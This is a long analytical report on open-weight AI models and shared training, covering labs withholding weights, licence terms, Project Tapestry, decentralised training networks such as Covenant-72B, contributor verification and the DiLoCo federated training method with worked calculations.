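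### When the next version stays closed

Bloomberg reported that in mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it presents as a match for the leading American models, without releasing the weights. Alibaba had been the most important supplier of open models. The Tony Blair Institute's charts show Alibaba's Qwen family overtaking Meta's Llama in total downloads and dominating new derivatives. At least one earlier Qwen model was also closed, since BestHub, a site for developers, lists Qwen 3.6-Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers. Developers who built on an open Qwen model still have it, but they cannot move up to the family's best model on the same terms, and they had no say in that decision.

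How much it matters to be stuck with an older model depends on the job. In Amazon's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.1 per cent of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, completed 58.3 per cent. An agency defending a power grid against attackers who use new models could not safely stay a generation behind. But a model that summarises hospital discharge letters well today will do it just as well in two years.

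Labs can also keep releasing weights but tighten the terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025 required only that very large products display the model's name, and a year later K3's licence added the rule on hosting. Large 4 restricts hosting, although its predecessor, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), was under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. BestHub reports that MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its model M2.7. Old versions keep their terms, so again the users who lose out are those who want the new version.

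Labs sometimes change what a model can do before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The decision may well have been right, but defenders use the same knowledge as attackers, and the national security agencies that will run the model could only learn of the decision afterwards.

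Competition between labs is the best answer to the risk that one of them will withhold its next model. On 6 October Mistral promised to release the weights of Large 4, and it did so on the 29th. Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November and met that date, and Amazon released its model's weights two weeks after Qwen4-Max. An institution that can tune any of these models does not need every lab to stay open. Suppose it could use models from four labs, each with a 30 per cent chance of withholding its next version. If the labs decided independently, the chance that all four would withhold would be about 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴).

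The four labs would not decide entirely independently. All of them need to earn back their training costs, so if giving away the best model stops paying for one, it may stop paying for the others. Two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, answer to the same government. Moonshot is also under pressure from Washington, which accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The true risk is therefore higher than 0.8 per cent, but still far lower than the risk of depending on one lab. Spreading the risk also costs an institution much less than helping to train a model, as long as it keeps its data and tests in a form that works with any base model.

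### Public models and company-led coalitions

Some drawbacks of a single-lab release come from secrecy, and a developer can remove them without sharing control. Switzerland's Apertus is an example. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can check how much training text was in their language, or look for a collection that worries them. But the larger of the first two versions has only 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as K3.1 Pro.

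At a meeting in Lausanne that the Swiss project's researchers helped to lead, participants said that others can repeat a training run only if they have the published data and know how the developers cleaned the text, in what order and proportions they mixed it, and how they set up the machines, according to EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026). With this information, a foreign university could in principle train a new version with ten times as much Khmer. Training would take a lot of computing, so for most users the option to retrain is mainly useful as a threat or as a way to learn.

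Some participants in Lausanne argued that advancing frontier AI takes a small, closely coordinated team that can make technical decisions quickly. Others wanted many groups experimenting in parallel. If the first group is right, a lab or a public institute has an advantage over a consortium that has to consult forty members. The meeting also discussed a looser alliance, informally called a "NATO of AI". Its members would share computers, technical standards and tests but keep developing separate models. They would get some of the benefits Project Tapestry promises without having to merge weights.

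Companies can also form coalitions, as Nvidia has done around its Nemotron models. Partners in such a coalition can influence a model before its release, unlike those who only download it. But a sponsor that supplies the chips and publishes the result can stop doing so, and a ministry outside the coalition has no more say than before. Not every industry alliance trains models together. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which more than 30 companies formed in July, aims to strengthen support for continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). The number of companies involved suggests that they do not take such access for granted.

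The table compares a typical single-lab release and a documented public model with the base model that Project Tapestry plans.

| | Single-lab open release | Documented public model | Tapestry-style base, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training data? | The lab | The public institutions that build it | Each member for its own site, and the consortium for the shared collection |
| Who can inspect the data? | Usually only the lab | Anyone | Members for shared data, but only the owner for data that stay on site |
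| Who can change the objectives? | The lab | The builders, or anyone able to repeat the training | The consortium, under voting rules it has yet to settle |
| Who can withhold the next version? | The lab or its government | The builders or whoever funds them | The consortium, or whoever runs the core |
| What does a user keep if relations end? | Downloaded weights and its own derivatives, under the original licence | The same, plus the code and data recipe | Its own data, computers and derivatives, plus the last base if the licence outlasts membership |

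Of the three options, Project Tapestry offers the most choice of data and objectives. It is harder to inspect than Apertus, because other members cannot check data that never leave a hospital. The three differ little in what a user keeps after being cut off. An institution that mainly fears being cut off can therefore get most of its protection by downloading a released model, while one that wants a base model with more of its language or its kind of science has a stronger reason to join Tapestry.

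### Tapestry's own start from an outside model

The AI Alliance plans to start Project Tapestry's training from an existing open-weight model. By doing so, it concedes that such models are good enough to build on today and that the consortium's members could not match them by training from scratch. For the first year or more, the members' practical choice is whether to adapt a lab's model alone or together.

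A consortium that adapts an open release has to produce something its members could not get alone, and it has to do so before the original lab releases a newer model. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro three months after it released K3's weights. If a consortium had started from K3 in July and spent those months agreeing on data rules, it would have had to choose in October between keeping an ageing base and switching to the new one. Some of its weight updates might carry over to a tuned descendant like K3.1 Pro, but they would be useless for a model that the lab had trained from scratch, and the sites would have to repeat their training.

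The plan allows that the members' private archives may add something outside labs cannot supply. If training on those archives does make the model noticeably better, the members would keep that advantage after switching to another base model, because they would still have the archives and the arrangements for training on them.

The consortium also has to decide which model to start from. K3.1 Pro would put members close to the frontier in programming, but they could not inspect its training data. They could do so with a documented public model like Apertus, though they would start much further from the frontier. Moonshot's licence conditions for K3 extend to derivative works, so if the consortium built on K3, a sponsor as large as IBM would need Moonshot's agreement before it could sell hosted access to the result.

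## The case for commercial networks that let outsiders join a training run

A lab that publishes its weights lets anyone use the model but still decides who trains it. The companies behind commercial training networks want to let anyone with suitable computers join the training. Epoch AI describes these companies' hope that thousands of small data centres or individuals can pool their spare computers for a larger run than any could manage alone.

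Prime Intellect, based in San Francisco, made this case in 2024 when it launched its first large training run. Its announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone to contribute compute and participate" and called open-source AI "the key to countering the risks of centralization". The company argued that competing with closed labs would take a coordinated effort to gather computers, talent and money. It planned a marketplace where anyone could offer their machines and a platform where anyone could start their own training run. The platform would do more for local control than the marketplace, because whoever starts a run decides what the model learns.

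Covenant AI, which ran a training network called Templar, wanted to stop selecting contributors. In *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on its largest run, it promised, "Anyone in the world can participate freely, with no approval process required". Open participation could appeal to a university whose government is on bad terms with the governments behind a consortium. The university could join without a committee's approval or a contract with foreign partners, and it could leave whenever it liked.

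### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) credit 30 providers of computing power, including companies and individual supporters, in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. Up to 14 machines, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, trained the model at once from five countries on three continents. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent one to seven minutes combining their weight updates. They were computing for 83 per cent of the time when spread across continents and 96 per cent when they were all in the United States. When a new machine joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The team added new machines only every few days.

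*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) says that INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors, despite the invitation to "anyone", and that the same was true of Consilience 40B, a model trained on Nous Research's network, Psyche. Anybody with the right hardware could help train the paper's own model, Covenant-72B. Training began in September 2025 and covered about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. The network merged at most 20 updates per round, and 16.9 on average.

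Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 different contributors took part over the whole run. They counted registrations on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and they treat 70 as a minimum because a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also hold several registrations, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have been involved.

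Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on these three models and on three others trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Who could contribute computers | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
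| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved partners | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved partners | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Developer only | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Developer only | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Developer only | 65.6 | 84.3 |

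Covenant-72B performs much better than the two earlier network models. INTELLECT-1 scored below the smaller Llama 2 7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues used, and Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B roughly matches the two models of its size that were trained in data centres. After tuning for conversation, it followed precise instructions better than K2 (64.7 per cent against 45.5) but solved fewer school mathematics problems (63.9 per cent against 79.0).

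However, Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". An institution that wants the most capable model today would do much better to download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Covenant-72B is mainly evidence that strangers can complete a long training run together.

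A 2026 run called Orion-100B used a larger model but trained it for only about two days. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion weights across 48 older Nvidia chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos meant only to show that the system worked, and it stopped the run after about 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so Covenant-72B took about 700 times as much. Orion-100B was not open to outsiders, since Macrocosmos rented the chips itself, but the company plans to admit untrusted contributors later.

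### Who can afford to take part

Covenant AI told contributors to Covenant-72B that they needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or the equivalent, to be competitive. Cruz estimates that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour, or roughly $108,000 for 90 days. He calls the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense", because almost nobody can join. Cruz is promoting a rival system, but his objection is sound. Contributors didn't need approval, but the cost of the hardware may be a bigger obstacle for a small university than an approval process would be.

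The chips have to be this powerful because every contributor holds and trains a complete copy of the model. Macrocosmos and Pluralis instead divide the model, so each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. A contributor to a network like Orion's could then join with a single chip costing about $1.25 an hour. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, reports on a Pluralis run open to the public, in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world helped train a model with 7.5 billion weights, some over connections as slow as 80 megabits a second. The machines dropped out so often that some combined their updates with only a tenth of their partners.

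Dividing the model among contributors makes it cheaper to join, but each contributor holds only part of the model. Somebody who leaves a network like Covenant's keeps a full copy of the latest weights. In a network like Pluralis's, they keep only a few layers, which are useless without the rest, so they depend on the organiser to publish the finished model.

### Checking contributors the organiser does not know

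In June 2025 Macrocosmos opened an earlier network to everyone, aiming to train a model with 15 billion weights. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overloading and deliberate attacks. Some contributors to an open network will try to collect the reward without doing the work, for example by sending random numbers or copying someone else's update. Pluralis has a program that authorises each machine and checks that it is running the right code. Snewin calls this a weak form of verification.

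Covenant AI built a stronger check called Gauntlet. It relies on validators, who deposit tokens and judge other participants' work. In each round, a validator runs quick tests on every contributor's update, such as whether it arrived on time and started from the current model. The validator then picks some contributors, applies each one's update to a copy of the model, and measures how much better the copy predicts a small sample of text. These scores update a running ranking, so one lucky round has little effect, and the network merges updates from the best contributors. It also scales the updates to a typical size so no single one can dominate.

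Gauntlet assigns each contributor particular text to train on so that it can detect copying. Suppose an update lowers the model's prediction error by 0.010 on the contributor's assigned text and by 0.006 on other text. Honest work should produce a gap like this, because a model usually improves most on text it has just seen. A copied update would have no such advantage on the copier's assigned text. If an update helps more with other text than with the assigned text, the validator gives the contributor a negative score.

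This check works only if the validator has the text that the contributor trained on. A hospital could not take part with its own records unless it showed some of them to the validator. A national library that trained on Khmer newspapers might greatly improve the model's Khmer, but a validator that tested its update on English web pages would find little benefit and might reject it. The method that lets Covenant AI accept contributors without approving them first therefore also limits them to common data.

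### Payment in tokens

Templar ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets" that each specialise in one kind of AI work. BlockEden.xyz (2026) explains that Bittensor converts the validators' scores into payments in its own currency, TAO, and pays more for better work. The network creates new tokens for these payments, so they can continue even if nobody wants the finished model. Contributors' earnings depend instead on what investors will pay for TAO.

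Contributors respond to such incentives quickly. During the Covenant-72B run, some improved their software and processed more text in the time allowed. When Covenant AI noticed, it shortened that time. This made the system more efficient, but it also shows how much control the organiser has over the terms of work.

Covenant AI depended on the same payments. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accuses Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network that was supposed to have no single owner. Three people formally manage the network's upgrades, but Dare says Steeves controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets. Unchained describes those payments as the team's income.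 TAO lost 15 per cent of its value within two hours of the announcement.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day. He said that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which affected the subnets' payments just as anyone's sale would. He did not answer the charge that he controlled the group of three. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that critics also faulted Dare for selling his own tokens as he left.

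Even if Steeves is right on every point he addressed, a large investor can cut a training project's income by selling tokens. A ministry that relied on that income to run its computers would be exposed to strangers' decisions. However, anyone can still use the finished model despite the dispute, because Covenant AI had published the weights under the Apache licence.

### A competition in place of a merge

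Steeves rebuilt Covenant's old subnet within days and renamed it Teutonic. Contributors now take the current best model, train it further however they like, and submit the result as a challenger, instead of having their updates merged. The network tests both models on the same passages of text. If the challenger predicts them better by a clear enough margin, it becomes the new "king", and its owner receives all the subnet's token payments until somebody else wins, according to TAO Daily.

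The first competition lasted 70 days, from June to August 2026. The winning model's download page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, lists 2,163 challenges, of which 203 succeeded. The model has about 8.6 billion weights, less than an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but it averaged 62.3 per cent across 11 tests, compared with 57.6 per cent for Covenant-72B. The organisers have since prepared a starting model with 110 billion weights, which greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* lists as not yet trained.

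Teutonic lets contributors choose their own hardware, methods and data, which gives them more freedom than any of the runs that merge updates. In principle, a national library could train on its private newspapers and enter the result. But the organisers choose the texts that decide the winner, so the library would gain nothing by improving the model in a language they do not test. It would also have to submit the complete weights of a model trained on its collection. Users of the winning model can learn little about its training data, since the download page does not name the data sets behind the competition. Test questions in the training data would inflate the scores, and the organisers have not documented any check for them.

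### Prime Intellect's return to the data centre

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning suits scattered computers because separate machines can generate the attempts without constant contact. To train the 32-billion-weight model described in the paper, the company used a network that outsiders could join without approval.

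*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained its next and best model, which has 106 billion weights, on up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The chips communicated over InfiniBand, the fast cabling used in data centres, so Prime Intellect appears to have gone back to a single cluster. It also started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, instead of pretraining its own. The resulting model solved 88 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition and did 8 per cent better on a programming test than Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air.

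Prime Intellect, which had invited outsiders to help train a model, got its best result by adapting one lab's open release. Outsiders could still contribute by writing practice tasks for models and sharing them on the company's public hub. Prime Intellect used tasks from the hub to train INTELLECT-3. People who write good tasks influence what a model learns, unlike people who lend chips, and writing a task costs far less than renting eight B200 GPUs.

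This change fits how Prime Intellect makes money. In 2024 the company raised $5.5 million to build a platform that *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) presented as a decentralised alternative for AI research. *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had annual revenue of more than $100 million and about 6,000 customers, and had just raised another $130 million from investors including Nvidia's venture arm. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* lists its income sources as chip rental, managed training, running finished models for customers, and isolated environments where AI agents can practise.

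Most of Prime Intellect's business is helping companies adapt existing open models. When it released INTELLECT-3, it pointed out that customers could use the same software and infrastructure on its platform, so the model also served as an advertisement. In June 2026 the company joined Nvidia's Nemotron coalition. An institution that wants local control can still use the platform to tune a model and then download the weights. But the company can prosper without running another training network open to the public.

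### What a contributor controls

If the health ministry from the earlier example bought a machine with eight B200s and joined a run like Covenant-72B, it would own its computers and could leave after any round. But Covenant AI had already chosen the model's design and the training text, which for almost the whole run was a public collection of English web pages. The ministry's machine would download and train on its share of those pages. The ministry would earn some tokens and get the same weights as anyone who waited for the release. Contributing would give it no more power over its data, its derivatives or the shared model.

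Prime Intellect also decided the mixture of training data for INTELLECT-1. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* notes that the text came mainly from four public collections. The company published the data as well as the weights, so outsiders could inspect its choices, but contributors had no right to change them. Participants in these runs have mostly supplied computing power for training that the organizers planned.

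A university consortium or a charity can let outsiders take part without asking them for chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that started in September on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, so that academics can follow the work and contribute to it. The model has 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Marin depends on a donor for its computing power, but it gives researchers more opportunity to influence how a model is made than a network that only uses their chips.

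Project Tapestry asks its members for private data, which the commercial networks leave out. It can do so partly because the members know one another. If a hospital in the consortium sends a worthless update, the others can call it, ask how it prepared the records, and ultimately enforce a contract. They can hold the hospital responsible without seeing every record. The drawback is that somebody must decide who may join, and a small institution without connections may find it harder to get admitted than to buy a machine.

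Flower Labs is a commercial company that participates in the Project Tapestry consortium. It stands to gain if more institutions train together, but its open-source software for federated learning does not require them to use common data or accept payment in tokens. Because the code is open, the consortium could keep using it, or pay someone else to maintain it, if the company lost interest or raised its prices.

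## Whether separate sites can train a model as well as one data centre

Institutions will only put up with the extra work of training together if the model is about as good as one trained in a single data centre. The AI Alliance treats it as largely settled that this is possible. Its page on Project Tapestry cites advances showing that "globally federated model development can match synchronous baselines". A synchronous baseline is a comparison model whose chips combine their corrections after every step, as they do inside a data centre.

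Project Tapestry's reference document supports this claim by citing a training method called DiLoCo, an open-source version of it, and a study of how well it works as models grow. The research is sound, but it mostly tested training in which computers rarely exchange updates. It provides much less evidence about sites with different data and unequal hardware, which a consortium of national institutions is bound to have.

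### How DiLoCo works

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the method in 2023 in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It resembles the averaging that Google used for phones, but each participant trains for longer between exchanges and the coordinator does more than take an average. A round has five steps:

1. All $K$ sites start from the same shared weights, $w^{(t)}$, where $t$ is the number of the round.
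2. Each site trains alone for $H$ steps on its own data. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser, which is a procedure for turning prediction errors into changes to the weights. Site $k$ ends with the weights $w_k^{(t)}$.
3. The site subtracts the weights it started with and sends the difference, $\Delta_k^{(t)}$, to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the differences from all the sites to get $\bar\Delta^{(t)}$.
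5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, applies this average to the shared weights, and the next round begins.

Steps 3 and 4 are simple arithmetic:

$$\Delta_k^{(t)} = w_k^{(t)} - w^{(t)}, \qquad \bar\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k^{(t)}$$

The outer optimiser keeps a running memory of earlier rounds, $m$, called momentum, which starts at zero:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \mu\, m^{(t)} + \bar\Delta^{(t)}, \qquad w^{(t+1)} = w^{(t)} + \eta\left(\bar\Delta^{(t)} + \mu\, m^{(t+1)}\right)$$

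Here $\mu$ sets how much of the memory carries over to the next round, and $\eta$ sets how far the shared weights move. Douillard and colleagues used $\mu = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.7$ and $H = 500$. With $\mu = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

Suppose a single weight starts at 2.00 and two sites move it to 2.10 and 2.04. The average change is 0.07. In the first round the memory also becomes 0.07, so the shared weight moves by 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.093, to 2.093. If both sites keep pushing the weight upwards in later rounds, the memory grows and momentum moves the weight faster. If their changes differ in direction from round to round, they largely cancel out.

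### How much time the sites spend waiting

Consider a model with 70 billion weights, the size of the larger Apertus. At 2 bytes a weight, an update is 140 gigabytes, and a site with a connection of 1 gigabit a second needs 1,120 seconds to send it. If a training step takes $s$ seconds and sending an update takes $C$ seconds, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

$$\text{idle share} = \frac{C}{Hs + C}$$

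With steps of 10 seconds, the results are:

| When the site sends an update | Training between updates | Sending | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, at 2 bytes per weight | 10 seconds | 1,120 seconds | about 99% |
| Every 500 steps, at 2 bytes per weight | 5,000 seconds | 1,120 seconds | about 18% |
| Every 500 steps, at 4 bits per weight | 5,000 seconds | 280 seconds | about 5% |

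The calculation assumes that the connection always runs at full speed, that every site takes the same time per step and that merging takes no time. It also leaves out the time each site would need to download the new weights afterwards. At the same speed and precision, this would raise the idle shares in the last two rows to about 31 and 10 per cent. The coordinator would need a much faster connection than the sites, because forty sites each sending at 1 gigabit a second would fill a 40-gigabit line.

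A site can keep training while it sends its update, although the example assumes that it stops. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues had each worker send its update in pieces, at 4 bits per number, while it continued to train. Quality stayed about the same for models of around a billion weights.

Covenant-72B's contributors compressed their updates much further. Each contributor sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. It added whatever it had left out to the next update, so small changes that kept recurring would eventually be sent. Including the labels that show where each number belongs, this comes to about 0.22 bits per weight. At that rate, the update in the example would take 15 seconds to send.

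Sending updates for even a much larger model looks manageable for institutions with good connections. At 4 bits per weight, an update for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take about three hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, but less than two minutes over the 100-gigabit links that many national laboratories have. The network is therefore unlikely to stop Project Tapestry. It is harder to know how several hundred steps of separate training affect the model.

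### What the comparisons with ordinary training found

Researchers usually judge pretraining by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They also use perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 15 equally likely ones.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a model with 150 million weights on C4, a collection of English web pages. Eight workers exchanged updates every 500 steps, and the model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Synchronous training with the same amount of text and computing, in which the workers combined their corrections after every step, did slightly worse, at 15.30. DiLoCo also communicated 500 times less.

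Douillard and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline, in which one model took eight times as many steps, each on a smaller batch. It used the same amount of text and computing as DiLoCo but took eight times as long, and it reached 14.72. DiLoCo therefore matches ordinary training only if training time is taken into account. Time usually matters to anyone training a large model, so the comparison with 15.30 is reasonable, but the 14.72 result also shows that separate training uses its text less efficiently than it could.

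When Douillard and colleagues increased the number of workers from 8 to 64, using eight times as much computing, the model's perplexity barely improved. Ordinary training also gains less and less from larger batches, and bigger models can make use of more workers, so this result does not rule out a consortium of forty sites. But such a consortium should not expect five times the benefit of eight sites.

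Charles and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of model size in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models with between 35 million and 2.4 billion weights, used the results to derive formulas for predicting loss, and tested the predictions on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. At 10 billion, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.090. DiLoCo reached 2.086 with two groups of chips training separately and 2.096 with four, both within 0.3 per cent of ordinary training. The penalty for training separately shrank as the models grew. With the smallest model and eight groups, DiLoCo's loss had been nearly 4 per cent worse.

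This is the best evidence for the Alliance's claim, but in most of their runs Charles and colleagues had their groups exchange updates every 30 steps, whereas Project Tapestry plans to wait hundreds or thousands of steps. In the example with 70 billion weights, exchanging every 30 steps would leave the chips idle 79 per cent of the time if updates were sent at 2 bytes per weight, and 48 per cent at 4 bits. A consortium with slow connections could not simply copy the settings used in these runs.

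Flower Labs, a member of Project Tapestry, has tested longer gaps. It built a system called Photon with researchers at the University of Cambridge, who used it in October 2024 to train a model with 7 billion weights from scratch (Flower Labs, 2025). Their paper on Photon reports lower perplexity than centralised training, with 64 to 512 times less communication. This is encouraging, though a federated method can beat a baseline partly because its developers tuned it more carefully.

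*Decoupled DiLoCo*, from Google DeepMind in 2026, lets the coordinator merge updates once enough workers have reported, without waiting for the rest. Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and found the model's quality competitive with ordinary training. Covenant-72B is six times larger and also did about as well as data-centre models of its size, but those models were trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

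Careful comparisons support the claim that separate sites can train a model as well as one data centre for models of up to about 12 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 200 times that size. The trend that Charles and colleagues found gives some reason to expect DiLoCo to keep working at larger sizes, and the Google teams have the computers to test this. Google also owned every computer in these experiments and could choose the text each one trained on.

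### When every site has different text

Most of these experiments gave every site a similar sample of the same dataset. If eight workers each train on a random eighth of the web, they learn roughly the same things and produce mostly similar updates. Project Tapestry is meant for sites with very different data, such as an Indian site training on Hindi court records and an Australian one training on scientific papers.

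A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has only one weight, $w$, and two sites with different data measure their losses as

$$L_A(w) = \tfrac{9}{2}\,w^2, \qquad L_B(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-10)^2$$

Site A does best when $w$ is 0 and site B when it is 10, but A's loss rises much faster as $w$ moves away from its best value. A data centre training on both sets of data would settle at $w = 1$, where the combined loss is 45. If each site instead trains alone until it stops improving, A ends at 0 and B at 10. Their average is 5, where the combined loss is 125. Repeating the round does not help, because A returns to 0 and B to 10. If the sites merge after every small step, their average movement is towards 1, so they settle at the same value as the data centre.

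Researchers call this client drift. A real language model has billions of weights, and many settings of those weights work about equally well, so there is often one that suits both sites. The damage is therefore usually far milder than in the example, but merging rarely still does more damage the more the sites' data differ.

Douillard and colleagues tested for drift by sorting the C4 pages into groups of similar text and giving each worker a different group. The final perplexity was almost the same as with randomly mixed pages, and the 15.02 they reported comes from the sorted version. Critics of DiLoCo sometimes understate this evidence. However, C4 contains only English web pages, so even a page about football and a page about mortgages share a grammar and most of their vocabulary. Workers' data would differ more if some trained on Hindi and others on English, which use different alphabets.

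*Decoupled Embeddings for Pre-training (DEPT)* (Iacob, Sani and Lane, 2025) addresses this harder case. It starts from the "curse of multilinguality", which also affects ordinary training. As a model of fixed size learns more languages, the languages begin to compete for its weights, and the model can get worse at each of them. Some of the conflict arises in the embeddings, the part of the model that turns each token into a list of numbers. A vocabulary chosen mainly for English may have a token for a whole English word but break a Khmer word into many fragments.

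In DEPT, each source of text can keep its own vocabulary and embeddings, and the sites merge only the rest of the model, which also makes the updates smaller. The DEPT paper reports that average perplexity improved by up to 20 per cent in models of up to about a billion weights. But a consortium whose sites keep separate embeddings does not yet have one model that everyone can use, because somebody still has to fit a common vocabulary to the shared part and train it further.

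Project Tapestry will face this problem early because it will start from an outside developer's model, whose vocabulary will already be fixed. If that vocabulary handles Khmer badly, a Cambodian site will need more computing for every page it trains on. The consortium will then have to either accept this or replace the embeddings and spend time repairing the model.

Starting from an existing model should help with merging, though. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a while, then trained two copies of it further on the same data in different orders. If the copies were made after enough shared training, averaging them produced a network that still worked well. Douillard and colleagues likewise gave their main DiLoCo model 24,000 steps of ordinary training before splitting the work. In June the AI Alliance described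 a similar plan, in which the consortium would develop a base model centrally and its members would then train it further at their own sites.

Project Tapestry's reference document lists two methods meant to limit drift, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, among the techniques of federated learning. FedProx penalises a site's weights for moving too far from the shared weights, which keeps the sites closer together but also makes each learn less from its own data. In SCAFFOLD, each site corrects its steps by comparing its own direction with the average direction of all the sites. The sites must therefore exchange a second set of numbers as large as the update, which would roughly double the traffic. Researchers developed both methods with networks far smaller than today's language models.

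A consortium could also avoid averaging. Murai Labs' *20 people, 20 GPUs, one model none could build alone* describes KALAVAI, a system in which everyone starts from the same model, trains a specialist on their own data and never exchanges updates. A small additional network called a router then sets how much each specialist contributes. The lab reports that the combined model did 14.2 per cent better than the best specialist when the models had 410 million weights, and 14.8 per cent better when they had a billion. It also did 14.5 per cent better than a single model that used the same amount of computing.

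*FlexOlmo* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on a larger scale. Data owners separately trained expert modules to fit around a shared public model. The combined model had up to 37 billion weights, with 20 billion in use at a time. It performed about 10 per cent better, on average over 31 tasks, than separately trained models merged by earlier methods.

These results suggest that a consortium may not need to merge its weights every few hours. If the sites' data differ so much that averaging works badly, it may be better to let each site train a specialist and combine the specialists once. The combined model would be larger, because the weights of all the specialists have to be stored, and a router may need to run several of them to answer one question. This approach would also change what members share. A Khmer specialist can answer Khmer questions, but training it does little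 to improve the common base that everyone else builds on, and Project Tapestry promises that improvement.

### When some sites have faster computers

In standard DiLoCo, no site can begin the next round until the slowest site has finished. Suppose an Indian site takes 10 seconds per step and an Australian one takes 40. If both must complete 500 steps per round, the Indian chips will be idle for three quarters of each round.

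The simplest remedy is to give the slower site fewer steps. With 500 steps in India and 125 in Australia, both sites finish after 5,000 seconds. However, if every step uses the same batch size, the model trains on four times as much Indian text as Australian text, so a technical decision about scheduling also changes how much each country's data influence the model. The coordinator could compensate by giving the Australian update more weight, but that update is also noisier because it is based on less text.

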